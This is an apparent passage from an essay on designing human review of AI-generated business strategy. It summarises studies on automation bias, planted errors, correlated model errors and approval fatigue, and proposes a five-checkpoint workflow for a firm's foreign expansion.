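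In an experiment at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, 180 people had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, with advice from an image-recognition model. The standard group earned 6 pence for every right answer. The other two groups earned 3 pence, plus a bonus for right answers they worked out themselves. One group got a flat bonus of 3 pence on every photograph, and the other got a targeted bonus of 6 pence only on photographs where the AI had low confidence.

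| Result | Standard pay | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer without trying | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Photographs completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The flat bonus nearly eliminated open reliance on the AI but lowered accuracy, so a firm shouldn't treat a fall in agreement as proof of better review. Some participants admitted choosing to answer alone for the bonus and then giving the AI's answer anyway. The targeted bonus worked better because it directed effort to the right photographs, but it also slowed people down. They got roughly 15.4 answers right per person, compared with 16.3 under standard pay (accuracy multiplied by the number completed). The extra accuracy could be worth the delay for a one-time decision, but nobody could promptly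 score a board's answer and pay the bonus.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that payment made people more willing to withhold an answer, with or without AI advice, but did not significantly reduce the advice's effect.

For years, airports have used planted errors, the remedy that Yin and colleagues propose for AI review. Software inserts an image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of an ordinary bag and tells the screener afterwards that it was a test. This keeps threats from becoming so rare that screeners stop expecting them. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that volunteers searching images similar to baggage scans missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

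In later experiments, Wolfe and colleagues attributed most of this effect to a change in threshold. People who rarely find anything become quicker to report that nothing is there. Planted errors may therefore make reviewers more willing to raise an alarm without making them better at recognising a real problem. Reviewers also need prompt feedback, which is easy to give on a false market figure but impossible on a disputed forecast.

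A firm can learn little about an analyst's catch rate by planting one or two errors in a major proposal. An analyst who catches half of all errors has a 25% chance of catching two out of two. If the firm planted 20 errors in routine reports over a year and the analyst caught 12, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, with a plausible range of roughly 40% to 80%.

### AI critics and human opponents

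*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested a second opinion from other AI models. The researchers gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases and access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. They had planted serious errors in three of the recommendations. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a coloured traffic light and a numerical rating that averaged the judgements of three models from different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

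The doctors received both kinds of information together, so the trial can't show how much the ratings contributed. The critics' task was also easier than it might be in practice, because the researchers had planted the errors in ChatGPT's recommendations and there was no particular reason for the other models to share them.

Natural mistakes are different because models can share them. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that when two models both got a question wrong on one leaderboard, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, well above chance. More accurate models tended to make more similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Suppose an AI analyst makes ten serious errors and a critic shares six of them. If the critic misses the errors it shares, it can catch at most four. A firm has particular reason to expect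 shared errors at the option-set check, because Romasanta and colleagues found that models favour the same fashionable strategies.

An AI critic is therefore more useful for pointing out what to check than for confirming that a proposal is sound. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports a field experiment on loan decisions in which disagreeing with the algorithm improved results when evaluators had noticed that its rationale contradicted itself, but too much disagreement made decisions worse. For the Mexican factory, a critic might flag that one table is based on stable wages and another on a labour shortage. An analyst can check that without relying on the critic's overall verdict. Asking AI systems to argue opposite sides is less certain to help. In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing people an AI argument for each verdict did not change their accuracy, although Rahman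 and colleagues found that AI debate helped with disputed public claims.

People have local knowledge that models may lack, but they also need permission to disagree. In *Group Approaches for Improving Strategic Decision Making*, Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) had groups of business students work on a strategy case. Experts judged that groups in which a devil's advocate attacked the proposal produced better recommendations than groups that sought consensus. The consensus groups were happier with the process and more willing to accept the result, so formal opposition may make a plan harder to carry out.

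Finding someone who really disagrees works better than assigning someone to disagree. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's Advocate Versus Authentic Dissent*, found that sincere dissent stimulated more original thinking than an assigned role. The refrigerator firm might learn more from a sales manager who opposes the Mexican factory than from a director who supports it but is assigned to argue against it for ten minutes. A red team, a group that attacks a plan as a competitor or enemy would, can test more of the plan but needs more staff and time. The case for red teams rests mainly on their use by armed forces and in computer security, not on trials with AI-generated strategies.

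### A workflow for entering a foreign country

The refrigerator firm could use these remedies to organise its five checks. No one has tested the whole workflow, and some parts are based only on reasoning.

| Checkpoint | Who reviews | What they see | What they do not see yet | What they may do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | An owners' representative and two directors | The owners' aims and the managers' draft brief | Goals suggested by AI, until they have written their own | Add or remove goals, send the brief back, or stop |
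| Option set | Two managers from different departments and an outside expert | All the options, including those the system discarded | The system's ranking and projected returns | Add or restore options, or send the list back |
| Evidence | Two analysts who did not work with the system | Original sources, calculations and main assumptions | The recommendation and the argument for it | Correct figures, mark guesses, or send a proposal back |
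| Selection | The whole board | Corrected proposals, the case against each, and the case for staying at home | The system's ranking and one another's votes, until each has recorded a view | Choose one, reject all, or send them back |
| Commitment | A director and an executive who did not sponsor the project | The reasons for the vote and current figures | The project team's case for continuing, until they have recorded a view | Proceed, delay or stop |

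The objectives check protects the firm from a brief that serves the wrong goal. The case for it rests on reasoning, supported by evidence that AI-written objectives are often incomplete. The reviewers could write their goals separately and compare them before opening the AI's list. The owners should raise any real disagreement about goals at this meeting, because a better forecast won't settle it later.

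At the option-set check, each reviewer writes down several ways to enter a market before seeing the system's list, to find any missing options, such as licensing. Romer and Rosenthal's model explains why even an option that nobody chooses can be valuable, but no trial shows that this check finds better strategies. Reviewers can see discarded options only if the system saves its work at each stage. *Beyond Black Boxes* recommends building AI systems for strategy around stable intermediate outputs, which would make this easier.

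The evidence check has the strongest experimental support of the five, although the experiments used small factual tasks. One analyst could trace the 14.2% return to the old survey while the other looks for assumptions that all four proposals share. They can use a model from another company to find possible contradictions to investigate. They should record their findings before asking the original system to defend its estimate, because GPT-4 persistently defended its answers to the BCG consultants. The firm can measure how well the check works by planting false figures in routine reports.

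The selection check guards against misaligned recommendations and weak arguments that are well written. Before seeing the system's ranking, each director records a choice, a level of confidence and the fact most likely to change that choice. "Not enough evidence" is a permitted answer. The board then sees the ranking and discusses the differences. The evidence for recording a choice first is mixed, and the evidence for devil's advocates predates AI. Hiding the votes and asking what fact would change a director's mind are supported by reasoning rather than tests, but both take almost no effort.

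For the commitment check, the board sets conditions for a new vote when it first approves the project. For example, it might require a new vote if borrowing costs rise by two percentage points or steel prices by 20%. Nine months later, the reviewers compare current figures with those conditions to find assumptions that are no longer true. The main advantage of this check is that the board sets the limits before the lawyers and engineers have spent nine months on the project. No trial described here tests such a check on an AI-generated plan.

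### Time, delay and cases for fewer checks

Suppose the five checks take 6, 10, 40, 28 and 16 hours of staff time, or 100 hours in total. At $200 an hour, they cost $20,000. For a factory that puts $100 million at risk, the checks pay for themselves if they reduce the chance of losing all of it by 0.02 percentage points. The same checks would cost 40% of the value of a $50,000 software contract. Delay can cost more than staff time, for instance if another company buys the Polish competitor while the board waits for its analysts.

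As in Sah and Stiglitz's hierarchy, each extra veto also blocks some sound proposals. If five independent checks each wrongly stopped 10% of sound proposals, 59% would pass. In the workflow above, only the last two checks can reject a finished proposal, so 81% would pass at the same error rate. The earlier reviewers can improve a proposal or send it back, but the firm should limit how many times they do so.

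Reviewers may pay less attention to each item when they have more to approve. In workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers that OpenAI's o4-mini had graded, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one and found this ineffective and frustrating. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) warn of similar "approval fatigue" among people who repeatedly authorise an AI agent's steps. They recommend pauses at important points, rotation of reviewers and practice that preserves their skills. The refrigerator firm would do better to have an analyst spend a day on the three assumptions that could change the decision than to have someone approve 300 search queries.

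Some reviews should be dropped when the AI's judgement is better than the reviewer's. In the earlier example with two people who are each right 70% of the time, the tie-breaking rule improves on the AI only if the AI is right less than about 84% of the time. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the rule lowers accuracy to about 87%. Jain and colleagues sent people only the 15% of sentences about which the AI was least confident. Reviewers were given evidence from the AI and decided by majority vote. Accuracy across all 1,918 sentences was 91.3%, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone. Like Agarwal and colleagues' selective review, this method is better suited to thousands of similar cases than to decisions about a handful of foreign factories.

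If the firm has good evidence that its system forecasts refrigerator sales better than its managers do, the managers should not change a forecast just because it feels too high. They could still correct it if they have information the system lacks, such as the fire at the Polish distributor, or can point to a contradiction in its calculations. The firm still needs to ask the owners what they want because, as Jain and colleagues point out, people are by definition the better judges of their own preferences. It might reasonably drop the second analyst's review of the sales forecast and keep the meeting at which the owners decide how much revenue they would give up for security.
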